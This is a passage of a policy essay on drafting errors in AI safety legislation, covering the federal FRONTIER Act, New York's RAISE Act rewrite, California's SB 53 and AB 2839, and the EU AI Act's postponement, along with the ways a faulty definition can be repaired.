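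The second case depends on the bill's definition of "deploy", which excludes giving a model to a third party "for the primary purpose of developing or evaluating such model". This exclusion is sensible for a handful of outside testers, but a company could also honestly describe a very large release as an evaluation. OpenAI, for example, launched ChatGPT in 2022 as a free research preview and asked the public for feedback. Capping the number of testers, or requiring them to work under a testing agreement, would close the gap.

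In the third case, the company would say that the same chatbot isn't "new" and that its deployment hasn't changed. A regulator would say that its improved ability to find flaws is a new feature. In the fourth, the preemption clause stops states from adopting or enforcing any law that imposes "new substantive obligations" on developers. California could argue that SB 53's duties, in force since January 2026, aren't new. But Trahan's office described SB 53 as one of the clause's targets, so the sponsors must have meant "new" in another sense, perhaps as additional to the federal duties. Deleting "new" would have made clear that the clause covers state duties already in force.

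### Numbers, exponents and deadlines

Official texts print the same threshold in several ways. The typeset pages of the House file lose the exponent when copied, but the plain copy that follows in the same file has "10^26". The summary from the Office of Rep. Trahan uses a true superscript, 10²⁶. New York's legislature also posts bills as plain text, which has no superscripts, so the exponent is lost if the symbol between the 10 and the 26 drops out.

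If the exponent disappeared from the enacted text, a university group that trained a small general-purpose language model would become a frontier developer. It would have to publish a report with each release and report incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million a day for violations. The heavier duties would reach few additional developers, because they also depend on revenue and spending. A court would almost certainly correct the error, because a threshold of 260 or 1,026 operations is absurd and the sponsors' summary gives the right number.

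A wrong digit is more dangerous because it looks right. With 10^25 in place of 10^26, the number of covered models on Epoch AI's mid-2025 list would rise from two to 33, and no judge could tell from the text alone that the number was a mistake. Writing the number in words helps only within one country, because the names of large numbers differ between languages. The American "one hundred septillion" is a hundred quadrillion in French or German, while an American quadrillion is only 10^15. The full figure, 100,000,000,000,000,000,000,000,000, is clumsy but means the same everywhere. Another federal bill, on data centres, already gives 10^20 in this form.

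The checker should also put every deadline on one calendar. Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer has ten days to request a hearing on a provisional emergency order, and the Secretary then has 30 days to decide. The order normally lapses seven days after the decision, but no later than day 45. If the developer and the Secretary both used all their time, the decision would come on day 40, leaving the Secretary five days instead of seven to issue the final order. If the decision came a week late, the provisional order would already have lapsed, and the Secretary can't issue another on the same facts. The schedule works, but it gives a developer a reason to wait until the tenth day to request a hearing.

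### What survives if a court strikes one part

When a court finds part of a statute unconstitutional, it must decide whether the rest can stand without it. American courts usually try to save the rest, and legislatures often add a severability clause instructing them to do so. The July text has no such clause, although section 8 expressly leaves courts free to hear claims that the emergency powers violate the Constitution.

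A general severability clause might do harm here. Suppose a company argued, as xAI did in Colorado, that a duty to publish information about its models violates its freedom of speech, and a court struck down the reporting duty in section 4. If the severability clause kept the preemption clause in section 9 in force, states could not impose their own reporting duty, and nobody could require the reports. A drafter can prevent this by adding a sentence that ends preemption on any subject where a court has struck down the federal duties.

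Section 8 has a similar problem. It gives the Secretary of Commerce the power to suspend a model, then makes that section the "exclusive means" by which any federal official, including the President, may limit a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. If a court struck out the power but left the exclusivity clause, no federal official could limit a model because of such a risk. A court would probably strike out both if it asked what Congress would have wanted, but the drafters could make that explicit in the bill.

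This check is worth doing even where a constitutional challenge looks weak, because it shows which clauses only make sense together. Legislators also delete clauses during negotiations, so the drafter can use the same check to see which definitions and references would also need to be removed if an amendment cut the preemption clause or the verifiers.

### Which slips would matter

Courts correct a drafting error only when both the mistake and the right correction are obvious. In 1993 the US Supreme Court disregarded misplaced quotation marks in a 1916 act that, read literally, meant a 1918 act had repealed a law on banks selling insurance. In 2004 it refused to add words that Congress had apparently dropped by accident from the Bankruptcy Code, and left Congress to amend the text.

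The lettered citations would pass that test, because alphabetical order shows which letter is correct. The wrong reference in the clause on duplicate lawsuits probably would too, because the matching clause in section 5 shows what the drafters meant. Courts are less likely to repair the missing fine for destroying records. Judges hesitate to extend a penalty beyond its words, and Congress might conceivably have thought an injunction was enough. The definition of "affiliate" seems to me the most serious error. A court would probably interpret it correctly, but it affects which companies owe the heaviest duties, and those companies can afford long litigation.

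The official record shows no corrections so far. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026), a bill-tracking page, lists only the text introduced on 23 July, which went to two House committees. Anyone citing one of these slips should still compare it with the print of H.R. 9925 on congress.gov, because the posted file predates the bill's introduction by a day.

Trahan's revised bill is a separate text and needs its own check. Hashim and colleagues describe its policy, including that it doesn't override stronger state laws. That change removes the worst result of losing the reporting duty and makes the dispute over "new" obligations matter much less, but it would not by itself have corrected any references. A staff member could search the revised text for "subsection (l)" and "through an intermediary" in a minute, and should do so before the sponsors ask other offices to sign on.

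### What these checks can't find

A bill can pass all six checks and still be bad, because they don't test whether 10^26 is the right number, whether a laboratory with no sales should have the lightest duties, or whether 50 deaths is too high a threshold. Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, and broken references were not among his complaints.

The graph also contains only the terms that a bill defines. The FRONTIER Act's graph omits "loss of control", "cyber weapon", "AI system" and "deployer" because the bill doesn't define them. To find such gaps, the checker has to read the operative provisions and underline each word on which a duty depends. Pham and colleagues suggest that future tools might look for missing arrows. That would be valuable, but a program would need some information about what the drafters intended.

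Comparing a draft with other laws catches another kind of omission. A reader who had never seen SB 53 might not notice that "directly" was missing from the clause on affiliates, because the clause reads smoothly without it. Section 4(e) of the FRONTIER Act forbids knowingly false statements only in the reports that accompany a model's release. SB 53 also forbids false statements about a company's compliance with its published safety framework. The federal drafters may have left that out on purpose, but the text doesn't show whether they did, so someone has to ask them.

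### Software and chatbots

A program can do the first three checks quickly if it can read the bill, which Pham and colleagues found surprisingly hard. Some legislatures publish bills as structured files and others only as PDFs, in which a strikethrough may vanish, making deleted words look like current ones. States also mark changes differently, and sometimes use the same marks for amendments to existing law and for edits to an earlier draft. Few files link a term to its definition. Software that guesses at the structure makes mistakes, which carry over into the graph.

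They recommend that legislatures agree on a common file format, with standard section names and a tag on each reference. They also suggest keeping drafts in a version-control system, which programmers use to see exactly what changed between any two versions. House drafters already produce bills in a structured format, which puts Congress ahead of many states. Tags would have exposed the FRONTIER Act's lettered citations as broken links, but not the three citations that lead to the wrong clause.

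House staff have also had the Comparative Print Suite since 2022. It uses language-processing software to show how a bill would change existing law, which is useful when a bill consists of instructions such as "strike paragraph (3)". The FRONTIER Act creates a new law, so the tool has little to compare.

There is little evidence that any of these tools improves bills. Pham and colleagues call their examples early case studies, and they did not test whether drafters with a definition graph found more errors than drafters without one. They also caution against applying the newest generative model to every task, which is reasonable for a check that an ordinary program can do the same way each time. A chatbot is more useful for inventing borderline cases, because a wrong suggestion takes only a minute to reject.

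Legislators have also used chatbots to write the text. In October 2023 the city council of Porto Alegre, Brazil, unanimously passed an ordinance on stolen water meters that a councillor, Ramiro Rosário, had generated with ChatGPT. He told his colleagues only afterwards. By his account, the draft contained ideas he hadn't asked for, including a 30-day deadline for the city to replace a stolen meter. He liked that idea, but a sponsor who asks a chatbot for a definition may not notice that the draft also adds policy. Added policy is no easier to spot now, even though the models have improved enormously since 2023 and write more convincing prose.

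For frontier bills, checking a draft with a chatbot also creates a conflict of interest, because the companies that make the best chatbots are the ones the bills would regulate. Even without any tampering, it is awkward to ask a covered company's product whether the definition of a covered company has a loophole. A staff member can reduce the problem by asking for things that a person can verify, such as a list of every cross-reference beside the words of the clause it cites. For the FRONTIER Act, that list would be a few pages long, and a careful reader could check it in an evening.

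## Repairing a definition after passage

A drafter who finds a faulty definition after the vote can no longer fix it alone. Someone with legal power over the text or its enforcement has to act, and each way of doing so has drawbacks.

| Route | Who acts | What can change | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amendment before the start date | Legislature and governor | Anything | Lobbyists get a second chance at the whole law |
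| Regulator's rules | An agency, if the statute gives it the power | The meaning of open terms, but seldom a number fixed in the statute | Months of procedure, and staff who understand the subject |
| Official guidance | An agency or attorney general | How officials read the law | A court can disagree and a successor can withdraw it |
| Delay | Legislature | Only the date | The people the law protects have to wait |
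| Court decision | A judge, once somebody sues | Whether a clause stands and how to read it | A judge can strike out bad wording but rarely supplies better |

### Signing on condition

Reinvent Albany's *Everything You Ever Wanted to Know About "Chapter Amendments"* (2023), a guide from a group that campaigns for open government, gives three reasons why New York's governors demand chapter amendments as a condition of signing a bill. The bill may contain a technical error, such as a reference to the wrong section; the governor may refuse to sign it without changes; or lobbyists, community groups or state agencies may have raised concerns about how it would work. Because the term covers all three cases, it doesn't show whether an amendment changed the policy or only corrected an error.

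New York's governor has ten days to act on a bill, not counting Sundays, or 30 if the legislature has adjourned. But that period starts only when legislators deliver the bill, and by custom they wait until the governor asks for it, according to MultiState's *New York's AI Safety Bill Faces Uncertain Fate*. A bill passed in June can therefore go undelivered until December. By then the sponsors are in a weak position, because a bill still unsigned at the end of the year dies, according to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*.

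If the governor and legislature agree on changes, the governor signs the original bill and publishes a memo describing the changes, and the legislature passes a second bill that makes them early the next year. The original version is the law until the second bill becomes law. The legislature's promise to pass the second bill isn't legally binding, although MultiState knows of no legislature that has broken such a promise.

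Bragg and Mellins (2024), in *How the Governor Upends Bills Before Signing Them*, found that Governor Kathy Hochul had amended about one in seven of the bills sent to her, twice her predecessor's rate. One deal removed the public database from a law meant to reveal who owns limited liability companies. Senator Brad Hoylman-Sigal, the bill's sponsor, still preferred the deal to a veto because he could seek the rest later. Advocates told the reporters that this is hard because few people get excited about the missing half of a law that has already passed. Hochul complains that legislators pass some 500 bills in little more than a week, leaving no time to negotiate before the vote. If she is right, the end-of-session rush is one reason so much of the bargaining happens after the vote.

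### The RAISE Act's second text

Both chambers passed the RAISE Act on 12 June 2025 and, according to Berman and Oberfield's *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation* (2025), delivered it to Hochul in December. Lapowsky reported in *New York's governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act* that the governor then proposed replacing the entire text with the wording of California's SB 53. Her sources had seen the edits, and one described the message as "Take it or leave it." Axios gave the same account from its own sources in *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025).

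The sponsors, Assembly Member Alex Bores and Senator Andrew Gounardes, won some things back before Hochul signed on 19 December. The table tracks four disputed points, using Lapowsky's report, City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025), and the final text.

| Point | Passed in June 2025 | Governor's proposal | Signed in March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
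| Releasing a model that creates an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Banned | Allowed | Allowed |
| Time to report an incident | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Incidents the developer only suspects | Reportable | Not reportable | Reportable on a reasonable belief |
| Maximum fine, first and later violations | $10 million and $30 million | $1 million for any | $1 million and $3 million |

The new version also measures a company's size by its revenue instead of its spending on computing, and no longer mentions distilled models. Legislators introduced it on 6 January 2026, the second chamber passed it on 11 March and Hochul signed it on 27 March (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). The rewrite took 288 days, compared with 99 days to pass the original bill. The new version takes effect on 1 January 2027.

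In her signing memo, quoted in DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), Hochul objected that the bill would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity". She had a point about some definitions. The June text did not explain which operations count towards the compute threshold, and the new text does. The release ban also depended on the phrase "unreasonable risk", and the Reason Foundation had complained in *New York's RAISE Act expands executive power over AI* that the attorney general would decide what that meant.

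Legislators can cure a vague duty by defining it or by telling an agency to. Here they deleted the duty, as industry lobbyists had asked, according to WAMC's *New rules for NY prisons, artificial intelligence* (2025). Lowering a fine from $10 million to $1 million doesn't make anything more specific either. Lapowsky's sources said Hochul's edits went further than the state's technology lobby, Tech:NYC, had requested. One suspected that she was frightened by a super PAC that had just launched an advertisement against Bores and that was funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president. Her spokesperson replied that donations don't affect her decisions.

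The sponsors nevertheless presented the result as a victory. Gounardes called it "the strongest law in the country" and Bores said it proved that SB 53 "is not the ceiling on AI safety". In their press release, *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (New York State Senate, 2025), they pointed to the shorter reporting deadline, the higher fines for repeat violations, and a new oversight office funded by developers. These are real gains over California's law, but much smaller than what the June bill would have added, because California already requires nearly everything that New York now requires of these companies. Tech:NYC (2025) praised the alignment with California for reducing the patchwork of state rules, which was also the best argument for Hochul's approach.

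### Three months with two laws

Between December and March, New York had an enacted text and another that was expected to replace it, and lawyers writing for clients had to choose which to describe. Berman and Oberfield wrote that the act would be enforceable in 90 days. An article in the National Law Review analysed the promised version and set aside the thresholds "as literally enacted". DWT's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* combined the enacted text's test of computing costs with the fines and office from the expected replacement, though neither text contained all three.

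The confusion has continued since the amendment. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) lists yearly independent audits and whistleblower protections among the provisions the rewrite removed, while MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) describes both as features of earlier drafts. Anyone copying a clause from the RAISE Act should check which version of the bill it comes from.

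The amendment also came eight days late. The act as passed was to take effect on 19 March 2026, the ninetieth day after it became law, but Hochul didn't sign the amendment changing that date until 27 March. The discarded version therefore appears to have been in force for those eight days, including its release ban and its fines of up to $30 million. The gap was too short to matter, but a longer dispute in Albany would have left companies bound by rules that the governor and the legislature had both agreed to drop.

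The replacement, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, has slips of its own, mostly where New York departed from California's wording:

- Section 1422(6) keeps companies' summaries of the risks from internal use out of public records, but describes them as made under section 1421. California puts the duty to send the summaries in its transparency section, the equivalent of 1421. New York moved the duty to section 1422 without changing the reference. A newspaper could argue that the exemption doesn't cover them.
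- Section 1428(5) fines anyone who operates a "large frontier model" in New York without filing a disclosure statement. The bill defines a large frontier *developer* and a frontier *model*, and nothing in between.
- The same clause covers a model operated "in part" in the state, although the duty to file covers one operated "in whole or in part". A laboratory that worked entirely in Manhattan would have an argument, if a poor one, that the fine doesn't apply to it.

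Hochul also promised in her memo that a developer reporting an incident with a model that an outsider had modified could describe the limits of its own knowledge. S. 8828 does not include this provision. The omission has little practical effect, since a company can describe those limits in a report anyway, but it shows that a promise in a non-binding memo can be dropped without explanation.

### Who may change the scope later

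Legislators can also prepare for repair in advance, by giving somebody the power to adjust a definition after the law has started.

| Law or bill | Who | Power over scope |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Department of Technology | Can only recommend changes to the legislature, once a year |
| New York RAISE Act | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Can write rules to implement the act, and recommend changes to any part of it each year from 2028 |
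| Colorado SB 26-189 | Attorney general | Can clarify when software "materially influences" a decision |
| EU AI Act | European Commission, subject to a veto by Parliament or national governments | Can change the compute threshold and the list of high-risk uses |
| Federal FRONTIER Act, July 2026 text | Under Secretary of Commerce | Can raise the thresholds but not lower them |

The attorney general lost the power to adjust SB 53's scope as a concession to opponents, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The opponents had a reasonable case, because that power would have let one official bring new companies under the law without a vote. Yearly recommendations replaced it, but they cover only the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". No official has to review "catastrophic risk" or "critical safety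 incident", although the gaps in those two definitions are at least as serious.

New York, by contrast, authorises its new office to adopt rules "as needed" under section 1429. Cooley and DWT both point out that no California agency has such broad power over SB 53. The office could define "loss of control", settle whether gross revenue includes a cloud company's commission, or explain which changes to a model are "material". It couldn't bring in a laboratory with $400 million in revenue, because the statute fixes the revenue threshold and a rule can't contradict it. Its power to add reporting or publication requirements is less clear. The office "may consider" them, and a company that disliked one could argue that considering a requirement is different from imposing it.

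The office, called DIGIT, also needs staff to use such powers. *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (Spangler, 2026) reports that its first full-time employee, hired in September 2026, was Marc Gilman, a lawyer who had run compliance at an AI security company. In November, registration for large developers opened and the attorney general set up a separate unit to enforce the act, according to *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (EconoTimes, 2026). Choosing a financial regulator helps because the department already handles cyber incident reports from banks and insurers, but it has less experience of judging whether a language model has deceived its developer.

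Officials can issue guidance more quickly than rules, and they need no special power to do so. Curl wants California's officials to publish acceptable error rates for the filters that keep sexual content out of minors' conversations with chatbots. He also suggests a periodic review for the rule that platforms must label AI-generated content where "technically feasible", with perhaps 12 to 18 months for platforms to adopt any newly feasible method. That would update the duty without an amendment.

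A company can rely more on the attorney general's guidance when nobody else can sue. Only the attorney general can seek penalties under SB 53, so if he announced that Airbnb needn't count the operations Alibaba used to train its model, Airbnb could rely on that until the next election, after which a new attorney general might disagree. California's law on pornographic deepfakes, AB 621, also lets victims sue. The attorney general can explain when he would enforce it, but a victim's lawyer could still argue for a different reading of the definition of consent.

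### What a court can do: *Kohls v. Bonta*

In July 2024 Christopher Kohls, who makes political videos, posted a parody campaign advertisement in which an imitation of Kamala Harris's voice mocked her candidacy. Elon Musk shared it. Governor Gavin Newsom wrote that manipulating a voice in this way should be illegal, and on 17 September he signed AB 2839. The legislature had been working on the bill since February and had added an urgency clause so that it would apply to the November election. The law took effect at once, and Kohls sued the same day.

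AB 2839 banned people from knowingly distributing "materially deceptive content" about candidates, election officials and voting equipment, in most cases during the 120 days before an election. The term meant audio or video that someone had intentionally created or altered digitally and that a reasonable person would take for an authentic record. Content about candidates also had to be reasonably likely to harm their reputation or electoral prospects. The ban applied only if the distributor acted with "malice", which meant knowing that the content was false or recklessly disregarding the truth. Any recipient of the content could sue.

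Parody was exempt only if it carried a label in letters at least as large as the largest other text on the screen. Kohls argued that a label that size would leave no room for the picture in his video. The definition already excluded jokes that no reasonable person would believe, so the label mattered only for parody that might fool someone, and creators had to guess in advance whether theirs would.

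Judge John Mendez blocked nearly all of AB 2839 on 2 October, 15 days after Newsom signed it. Because the law restricted speech based on its content, the state had to show that it had chosen the least restrictive means of protecting elections. California compared the ban to defamation law, which also punishes damaging falsehoods. Mendez answered that defamation requires actual harm, while AB 2839 required only a likelihood of harm to something as indefinite as electoral prospects. Candidates could already sue for defamation and publicly rebut a false video. He found the parody label too burdensome and called the law "a hammer instead of a scalpel". He left in place only a rule on spoken disclosures in audio-only recordings.

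In August 2025 Mendez struck down the law for good on free-speech grounds. He also struck down a companion law, AB 2655, which required large platforms to remove or label similar content. He based that ruling on section 230 of the federal Communications Decency Act, which protects platforms from liability for what their users post.

Some of the faults in AB 2839 were definitional, and the legislature might have corrected them with more time. It could have required actual harm, exempted obvious parody without requiring a label, and let only the people depicted sue. Those changes would have brought the bill close to existing defamation law, so the legislature would also have had to decide whether a new statute was worth having. A better definition would not have saved AB 2655 from section 230. AB 2839's urgency clause left no time for guidance or an amendment before the first lawsuit. The fastest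 remedy came from a court, which could strike the law down but not rewrite its definitions.

### Buying time

A legislature that postpones a law keeps the text and gains time to improve it or prepare for it. The EU postponed its AI Act's duties on high-risk systems through the Digital Omnibus, which entered into force on 27 July 2026, The National Law Review reported. Duties for sensitive uses such as hiring and credit moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Duties for AI built into products that already have safety rules, such as medical devices, moved from August 2027 to August 2028.

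The European Commission's main reason for the delay was that companies didn't yet have the guidance they needed to comply. They were supposed to show compliance by following technical standards, but the standards bodies were well behind schedule. The Commission also missed its own February 2026 deadline for guidelines on which systems count as high-risk. It first proposed that the duties start once it had confirmed that the standards and other support were available, with the two later dates as the latest possible start. The final law uses only the dates. Fixed dates are easier for companies to plan around, but the duties will apply even if the standards aren't ready.

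Postponing a law does not change its definitions. A recruiter still won't know whether its software is "not materially influencing" decisions until the Commission or a court gives examples. An applicant whom that software wrongly rejects in 2027 will have fewer rights than the original Act would have provided. Colorado also postponed its law, failed to agree on a repair, and replaced it.

Legislation that delays existing rules also tends to add new ones. The Digital Omnibus added the ban on nudification apps. California's AB 853 postponed the first duties under the state's AI Transparency Act until August 2026 and created new ones for online platforms from 2027 and for camera and phone makers from 2028.

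### Correction or renegotiation

The Rockland County Business Journal carried a favourable description of chapter amendments as keeping a law's goal and changing only how to reach it. That fits many of them but fits the RAISE Act poorly, because the act lost its ban on unsafe releases and its coverage of laboratories without revenue. Legislators made a necessary correction to the June bill's missing counting rule, but the rest of the rewrite was a second negotiation in which one side could kill the bill by doing nothing.

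To tell a correction from a change in policy, it helps to ask whether both sides would have wanted the change if they had already agreed on the policy. The counting rule passes this test, and so would adding the missing half of "in whole or in part". Lower fines and the revenue test fail, as does nearly everything AB 853 added. Rules written under a narrow power, such as the Colorado attorney general's power over one phrase, stay closer to correction because the official can't trade the phrase for something else, although the two sides still argue over it.

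A legislature could keep a repair separate from policy changes by passing a bill limited to technical corrections, roughly as the British Parliament did when it rushed through the fixes for caravans and railway police. That works best when the stakes are low. New York could repair section 1428(5) with one line in 2027. But Hochul was already talking in September about investigating an AI "kill switch", which would need new legislation because the office's rules can only implement the existing act. Any bill amending the RAISE Act would give her a chance to add one, and the companies a chance to ask for something in return. Sponsors who like the law as it stands may decide to leave "large frontier model" undefined.
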